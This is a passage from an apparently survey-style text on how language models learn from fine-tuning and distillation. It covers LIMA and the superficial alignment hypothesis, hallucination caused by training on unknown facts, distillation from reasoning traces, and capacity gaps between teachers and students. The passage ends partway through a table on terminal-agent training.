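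The comparison with Vicuna doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the amount of data, the choice of tasks and the teacher also changed. The explanations probably helped, since written-out steps suit a small network, which can do only limited computation per token, and later student models trained on long reasoning traces made much larger gains. But most reasoning problems supply the facts they depend on, so Orca's results do little to challenge the earlier finding about factual knowledge.

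### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a student model picks up style quickly but hardly any knowledge, one might stop trying to teach it knowledge after pretraining. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it implies that a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training.

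"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from online communities: 400 highly rated Stack Exchange answers, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers similar in style, for instance by removing Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. Human judges compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

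Most of LIMA's targets were human text, which the base model would not have written in that form. The knowledge in them was probably much closer to the model's own, because popular answers to popular questions tend to repeat what is already all over the web. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity did not track the quality of the model's writing, so they chose among saved versions of the model by hand. With only 13 training examples of refusing a harmful request, LIMA still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it did worse when the harmful intent was implicit.

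The main evidence for LIMA, however, is the kind of preference judgment that had favoured ChatGPT's imitators. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared such judgments with measured accuracy. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the math copy 0.24%. The judge did favour the more accurate copy on questions that require combining several facts, so judges don't always put style ahead of accuracy.

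Raghavendra and colleagues also trained several models on up to 10,000 examples and found that scores kept rising. They fit the curves with a power law, with the score proportional to *D*^(1/*b*) for *D* examples. If *b* were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so such a curve must eventually flatten. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

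This is good evidence that a few examples aren't enough for a model to reach its best performance. It's weaker evidence that the later examples taught a new skill, because they might have made an existing one more reliable. Evidence from inside the networks is just as hard to interpret. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal representations before and after SFT are almost the same until the last few layers, which is what we'd expect if training made only superficial changes. But when they trained only selected layers, training the middle ones worked best, scoring 37.5% on GSM8K compared with 28% for training at every depth.

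Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a quantity of information. They define the complexity of a task *T*, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

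$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P): \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, a set of small changes to the weights or a compressed training set. The hypothesis is then that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program when the model is available.

The measure is closely related to perplexity. The researchers compress the training examples with the model itself, using a method that takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode a token of probability *p*. An answer the model would write once in 800 attempts takes about 9.6 bits, and a less likely answer takes more. By this measure, a training set therefore contains less information the closer it is to the model's own outputs.

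On GSM8K, none of the three pretrained models in the study solved more than 29.6% of problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The best of these short programs were mostly prompts with a few worked examples. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and larger ones added little. Both sides could therefore be right about their own experiments, because a tiny amount of information can produce most of the performance, while the remaining few points can require hundreds of times more.

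The definition doesn't set how short a program or how high a score should count. The program lengths are also only upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. And one of the study's results fits the original wording poorly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, using a program of several gigabytes. After the developer's full post-training, they could reach 82.8% with a very short program. The post-training included GSM8K's practice problems, which may explain some of the increase, but it appears to have done more than select a format.

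### How a student takes in facts it doesn't know

Training on targets that state facts a student lacks may teach it to guess confidently, as the birth-year example suggested. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such targets by controlling how many the student was trained on. "Hallucination" here means a false statement presented as fact.

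They first had to find out what the student, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of example questions. For each set they recorded the answer formed by always taking the most probable token, along with 16 answers sampled at random, which made 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | How the model answered before training | Example | Share of questions |
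|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The sorting held up well. Even after fine-tuning, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

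The researchers then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model could recite every training example, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple regression describes the pattern:

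$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the fraction of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If the dataset is split evenly between known and unknown facts, the formula predicts that learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question, at a bit over a third of the rate.

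Averages can understate the damage. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on highly known facts left that accuracy above 98%.

Although highly known facts were the safest training examples, "maybe known" facts were the most useful. Training on "maybe known" facts raised accuracy on other facts in that group to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. The datasets had the same format, so learning the format can't explain the difference. Training had changed how well the model retrieved facts it already had. That is a bigger change than the superficial alignment hypothesis allows, but much smaller than teaching the model new facts.

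Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The student then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training did not lower that accuracy. But it answered only 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, so it had also learned to decline some questions it could have answered.

These results came from one model and short answers, and the harm appeared in runs with far more passes through the data than developers normally use. Later studies removed most of these limits and found the same basic result.

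### Forgetting by resemblance

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to about 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out, accuracy stayed near its peak. In a more realistic test, they trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak but ended only about 2.5 points below where it had started. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore also reduces accuracy on known facts, but by much less.

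The researchers then tested why the student got worse at facts it already knew. Training might give it a habit of guessing, new facts might push out old ones for lack of room, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, the researchers taught the student which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A habit of guessing or a shortage of room should do about equal harm in both cases. Yet a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the student's score on real facts by 39 points, while a million about codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, partly code-like names caused intermediate losses, which were larger when the model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

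Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has an internal representation *k* and each country an output direction *u*. One training step on a new place *j* in country *a* changes the score of any country *y* for an old place *h* by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where η is the size of the step and ū the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, while the same lesson about a random code hardly affects Milan.

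In both cases the student was learning to match a place it had never seen with an arbitrary country, so the targets were about equally far from its knowledge. Yet the harm depended on how similar the new questions were to old ones, which is hard to explain with a simple view of distance.

The most successful remedy limited how far the student's predictions could move. The researchers saved a copy of the student after one pass through the known facts, then trained on the full dataset with a penalty on the KL divergence between the saved copy's next-token probabilities and the current student's. The drop in performance on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the student still learned nearly all the new ones. A penalty that kept the weights close to their earlier values helped far less, which suggests that closeness in outputs matters more here than closeness in weights.

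In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented a set of biographies and taught a model some of them through further pretraining, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. They then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes: birth year, death year, university and field of study. When every example of one attribute was unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half after only three passes through the data. Even a few unknown examples did serious harm if there were no known examples of the same attribute, but they did much less harm when mixed with known ones. The overall share of unknown facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

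Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when predicting the next. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the wording around it. That adjustment would be reasonable if names no longer helped predict the answer, as was the case for a whole category of training questions. Adding a few known facts near the end of training largely restored the attention to names and the accuracy.

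### Learning when to answer

The evidence for interference doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage only on questions the model could answer well beforehand. A habit of guessing would appear mainly on questions the model can't answer, where it should admit ignorance.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied both kinds of question using ordinary instruction data and long answers. They split about 3,500 human-written answers into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each claim. It consistently recalled 79% of the claims that depended on stored knowledge. Another model then rewrote the answers to leave out the claims that Qwen had not consistently recalled, or to decline if too little remained.

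They asked two students, one trained on the original answers and one on the rewritten answers, to write biographies of 500 people. A fact-checking system could support 36% of the claims made by the first student and 56% of those made by the second. The second student also declined 252 requests, while the first declined 4. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the first student had made things up. But the second student made only half as many supported claims, 2,561 compared with 5,061. The implied number of unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a false claim is compared with a missing true one. The second student also refused some harmless requests that needed no special knowledge, including creative writing.

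A further experiment varied only the mix of claims, with the same number of refusals and answers in each training set. The student declined 214 biographies when the targets contained only known claims, 13 when half the claims were unknown, and 4 when all were unknown. The share of supported claims was 52%, 40% and 39%, respectively. Nearly all the harm had appeared once half the claims were unknown, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady growth in errors.

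This is probably because the first training set follows a rule the student can learn, which is to answer when it knows and decline when it doesn't. When half the claims in the answers are unknown to the student, the examples no longer fit that rule. The student sees just as many refusals, but they don't reliably show it when to decline. This supports the guessing account for unfamiliar questions, while interference better explains the loss of familiar facts. The two effects can occur together, and they need different remedies. A penalty on changes in the student's predictions protects what it knows, but the student still needs targets that show it when to decline.

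Letting the student write its own targets did not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues tested FLAME, an existing method that replaces human answers to factual prompts with the base model's answers. These targets should be close to the student's usual outputs and, in principle, draw only on what it knows. After this training, 34% of biographical claims were supported, compared with 36% after ordinary SFT. The base model's long answers mix invented details with remembered facts, and training on them teaches the model to keep inventing details. Checking the answers against Wikipedia before training, and dropping the claims that failed, raised the supported share to 42%.

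## What students learn from reasoning traces

Most student models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 trained on finished answers. A finished answer to a hard problem is a distant target, because the student must predict the conclusion with far less computation than it took to reach it. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers, spreads that computation over thousands of tokens, so the student can predict each token with only a small step beyond the text so far.

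*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem of finding the *n* for which the smallest value of a certain sum of square roots is a whole number. The polished solution derives √(*n*⁴ + 289), factorises and arrives at *n* = 12. In the trace before it, the model treats each term as the long side of a right-angled triangle, considers a geometric argument, switches to calculus and reaches the same expression. It then writes that this looks too simple, rechecks its steps, and confirms that putting 12 into the formula gives 145. Guo and colleagues note that human-written solutions often leave out this kind of reflection and checking.

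### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got its traces mainly from reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues rewarded a base model with 671 billion parameters for correct final answers and a fixed layout. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and included more checks and changes of approach, although this training contained no examples of either. DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the same project, writes more readable traces.

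The researchers then used SFT alone to train six smaller models on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem, the researchers sampled several traces from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only those with correct answers. The other 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the dataset had about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used.

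The table gives percentages correct. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
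| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored well below it on science and programming. The science result fits the earlier finding that imitation transfers little factual knowledge, since graduate chemistry questions depend on facts that such a small model may never have stored.

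For the reinforcement learning row, DeepSeek trained a Qwen base model of the same size for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The student that copied traces scored higher on every test, with a 26-point lead on AIME. The traces came from a model about 20 times larger, which had already found methods that the student might never have tried on its own. Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. These models' answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores hardly improved. The 32-billion-parameter comparison is based on one reinforcement learning run, and it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher.

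### What a thousand traces can do

Far fewer examples can produce much of this gain. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write a trace for each. They removed most questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples raised it to 53.3%, one more problem out of 30, while training on 1,000 chosen at random raised it to only 36.7%.

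In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples selected from tens of millions of problems. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, while earlier SFT models trained on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5%.

Both papers assume that the student already has most of what it needs. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining includes so much reasoning that the 1,000 examples only activate an existing ability, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Ye and colleagues say that the student must already have learned the relevant mathematics and that the examples must show in detail how to use it. They point out that newer models are pretrained on far more mathematics. By their figures, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, while Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens of all kinds.

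In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained eight student models on 17,000 reasoning traces from R1. They also gave the untrained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After training, a student scored about as well with one try as its untrained version did with 2 to 16. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B solved less than 10% of one set of olympiad problems even with eight tries, and it gained little from training. This suggests that a small set of traces mainly makes a student reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

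A student that starts far from its targets may need more training examples. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student had 47 times as many and reached 50.4% on AIME, although the tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Pretraining may also have included traces from other reasoning models. Guo and colleagues found many answers from OpenAI models among the web pages in their pretraining data. As a check, they applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can therefore develop in a model that has never seen such traces, though this doesn't show how much earlier exposure helped the students of s1 and LIMO.

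### Changing the content or the structure

Only 53.6% of the traces in s1 led to a correct answer, yet training on them made the student much more accurate. Li and colleagues investigated which parts of a trace matter. They took 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and trained a fresh copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of several altered versions. To alter the structure, they had another model split the traces into steps wherever QwQ backtracked, checked something or changed approach. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. They left the polished solution after each trace unchanged.

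| Training traces | Share altered | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 54.2 |
| Original correct traces | – | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | – | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced at random | 20%, 50%, 70%, 100% | 64.5, 64.2, 62.0, 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 20%, 50%, 100% | 62.3, 65.9, 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%, 67%, 100% | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |
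| Steps deleted | 33%, 67%, 100% | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
| Steps replaced from other problems | 33%, 67%, 100% | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Shuffling all the steps in the reasoning traces removed most of the gain from training, and deleting or replacing all of them left the student worse than before training. Training on traces with wrong final answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and three AIME problems accounted for 2.5 of those points. Differences this small are weak evidence, because removing a fifth of the marker words did more harm than removing half of them, and the same untrained Qwen model scored 16.7% on AIME in this study but 26.7% in s1.

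The collapse to 2.7 shows that Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that structure matters and content hardly does. The collapse may have come so suddenly because the correct digit remains the most likely one until every digit is random. When 70% of digits are random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so a student can learn the correct one. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write meaningless numbers. So students may tolerate errors in content as long as the errors aren't all the same.

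Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found similar tolerance in several Qwen and Llama models. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and trained separate students on the 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the problems whose incorrect solutions they had trained on. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on these problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions. Harder problems produce more incorrect solutions and may also be better practice, which weakens the comparison.

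In another of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter student on many sampled solutions to 444 problems that it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. This helped the student almost as much as training on 3,000 random problems. New facts are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the student could already solve these problems.

### When a way of writing is a way of working

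In the ChatGPT experiments, a student could copy the layout and tone without changing whether its claims were true. But a student that learns to write "let me check this" in its reasoning traces can go on to write out a check that changes its answer.

Muennighoff and colleagues intervened when their student model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. They blocked the stop marker and inserted the word "Wait", and the model counted again and found three. Doing this repeatedly raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, before the benefit levelled off.

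But students can also copy these habits without the reasoning. After training on shuffled traces, Li and colleagues' student began more than 92% of its answers with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as before training, and its average score was slightly lower. A student whose traces contained none of these words still kept most of the gain. The words are neither necessary nor sufficient for the skill itself, which is to return to an earlier result and test it.

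The least probable tokens in a reasoning trace can be among the most useful for a student to learn. SFT pushes the scores of improbable tokens up strongly, and *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes multiplying this push by the token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the push from 0.99 to about 0.01. Yu and colleagues found that the gentler loss worked better on simple solutions averaging 426 tokens but much worse on complex traces averaging 9,062. They argue that improbable tokens are mostly noise in simple solutions, but that many in long traces mark a change of direction that the student needs to learn. Two students trained on complex traces with the gentler loss wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 under the standard loss, perhaps because they had not learned when to stop.

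### Learning from searches that fail

A simple arithmetic game makes it easier to see why a messy target can teach more than a clean one. In Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. To make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, one can write 2 + 3 = 5 and then 5 + 5 = 10. A search for the same solution, adapted from an example in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), runs as follows:

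1. Try 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. These give 13 or 7, so go back.
2. Try 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 or 1, so go back.
3. Try 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. These give 10.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems with four starting numbers. One model trained on the optimal solution to every problem, and the other on transcripts from 12 simple search strategies, including all the dead ends. Only 57% of these transcripts reached the target. On problems with new sets of numbers, the first model solved 25.7% and the second 51.3%.

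The clean solution begins with 2 + 3 = 5, but the text before that line doesn't show why this is a better start than 2 × 5 = 10. A search program found the better start by trying the alternatives, and the target omits that search. To predict the first line reliably, the student would have to do the whole search in a single step. A small network probably can't do that, so it can only learn to write plausible first moves with the same confidence as correct ones.

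Each line in a search transcript follows from the lines above it by a simple rule. During training, the student also sees many dead ends and what to write after them, so a bad move doesn't have to ruin the rest of its answer. The student thus gets some of the practice in recovering from errors that DAgger provides, without a teacher to correct it.

The comparison favours the search model because it could try many combinations within one answer and got credit if a correct solution appeared anywhere in its text. The other model had only one attempt. Giving it several attempts, with a program to check the arithmetic, might have closed much of the gap.

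Once a student has learned to search, clean solutions can be far from its own outputs. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gave a search-trained model the opening moves of an optimal solution and had it continue. Transcripts that began with more optimal moves were less probable under the model.

### Transfer to new kinds of problem

Most of these students did well on mathematics after training on it, often using earlier problems from the same competitions. There is good evidence that some of the gain extends beyond mathematics. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) tested the LIMO model and a successor to s1 on difficult tasks in other areas. Both improved consistently, while training on short mathematics solutions did not produce such a broad gain.

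Yu and colleagues also found that training on mathematics alone raised scores in science, general knowledge and programming. Some of this improvement probably came from learning to give answers in a usable format. Before this training, their Qwen3 4B model scored 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Format is a less likely explanation for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose programming score rose from 17.7% to 21.5%, because that model had already learned to follow instructions.

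The clearest failure to transfer comes from a controlled experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). A model was trained to apply a rule twice, where the rule shifts each letter 13 places, so A becomes N. When asked to apply the rule only once to AABD, the model should have answered NNOQ. But it had learned the number of steps as a fixed part of the format, so it padded its trace to two steps and ended with AABD, the letters it had started from.

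A large pretrained student has seen problems of many lengths and can be more flexible. The student that Li and colleagues trained on unaltered traces wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,000 on the harder AIME. But pretrained models sometimes copy too closely. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) put R1's traces for similar problems into the prompts of five models: two students distilled from R1 and three Qwen3 models. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16 points, depending on the model, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. In one case, the model applied the example's rule against choosing any two neighbouring chairs to a new problem that ruled out only three in a row. This tested prompting, so it shows how a finished model uses an unfamiliar trace, not what the model would have learned from training on it.

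Training on expert solutions can produce a similar failure. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT on them gave some of the best scores on the training problems but worse results on test benchmarks. The paper attributes this to shortcuts in the solutions, which can explain an answer to a reader but are less useful for finding one. The same happened with traces closer to the student's own writing style. Familiar wording therefore doesn't help much if the writer already knew the answer and worked towards it.

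Training on reasoning traces can make a large student worse at easier mathematics. Li and colleagues tested their Qwen student on grade-school problems in several languages. It scored 42.3% before training, 33.7% after training on 17,000 R1 traces and 33.0% after training on the same number of QwQ traces, even though both sets made it much better at competition problems. QwQ itself scored only 19.1%, so the student may have picked up this weakness from QwQ along with its way of reasoning.

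## Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

Developers can often choose among several teachers to produce training targets for a small model. The most capable teacher is the natural choice, but its outputs may also be the furthest from what the student would write. Researchers call it a capacity gap when a student does worse because its teacher is too capable relative to it. They test for this by keeping the student fixed and changing only the teacher.

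### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) pretrained students to match the next-token probabilities of many different teachers on web text. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The researchers measured each model by its loss on text it had not seen, where lower is better. They found a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

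$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

- *L_S* is the student's loss and *L_T* the teacher's.
- *N_S* is the number of parameters in the student and *D_S* the number of tokens it trains on. The last bracket shrinks as either one grows.
- *L̃_S* is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens.
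- The other symbols are positive constants, which the researchers fitted to their experiments.

Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall in imitating its teacher. For a given student and amount of data, this shortfall behaves like *K*/*L_T*^*p*, where *K* is a constant. The exponent *p* drops from *c*₀ + *c*₁ for weak teachers to *c*₀ for strong ones, with the change around *L_T* = *d*₁*L̃_S*. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second.

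Some invented values show how a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. If *p* is 4 and *K* is 10, a teacher with a loss of 3.0 produces a student with a loss of 3.12. Lowering the teacher's loss to 2.5 reduces the student's to 2.76, and lowering it to 2.1 reduces the student's to 2.61. But when the teacher's loss falls to 1.8, the student's rises to 2.75, because the shortfall grows from 0.51 to 0.95. The student's loss is lowest when the shortfall equals *L_T*/*p*. A larger student or more data makes *K* smaller, which moves this minimum towards stronger teachers.

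The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula, because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. By this account, a teacher no larger than its student could still be too strong if it had trained on far more text. Because all its constants are positive, the formula never predicts that a student will beat its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.

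In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found an older rule based on size alone, that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They fitted this rule to models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, then tested it by making 3-billion-parameter students from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. The students scored 22.5% and 18.9%, respectively, on a reading test. However, the researchers made each student by cutting parts out of its teacher, so the two students also had different starting points. The cuts removed about three quarters of the larger teacher's weights and a little over half of the smaller one's. Busbridge and colleagues treat the linear rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the ideal amount of text for its size.

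Both studies used the teacher's full probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the gap might matter less when the student sees only sampled text, because one sampled token carries much less information than the teacher's full distribution.

### Small models and long reasoning traces

A similar gap does appear with sampled text. For *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to the 7,500 practice problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Another was between solutions from Qwen teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for eight of the students.

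| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

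Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and say it affects students with 3 billion parameters or fewer. That threshold fits the results for trace length better than those for teacher size, since both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the larger teacher. Some of the differences depend on very few problems. The Qwen 3B student scored 3.1 points higher after training on short traces than on long ones, and 1.3 of those points came from two AIME problems.

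Size probably explains only part of the gap. The gap was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size, and it was usually larger for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. This fits LIMO's argument that a student must already have the relevant knowledge.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues tried mixing the data, with one long trace for every four short ones. The Qwen 3B student averaged 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8. The researchers suggest that the easier examples bring the dataset closer to the student's own outputs, so the student can learn from the harder ones.

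### Agents that check before they act

The clearest reversal comes from agents that type commands in a terminal and read the output. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into about 15,000 tasks with automatic tests. Four teachers attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 8,100 successful runs from each on the same set of tasks. They trained each Qwen3 student on a single teacher's runs and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate 89-task benchmark.

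| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Average turns per run | Actions after a relevant check (%) | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
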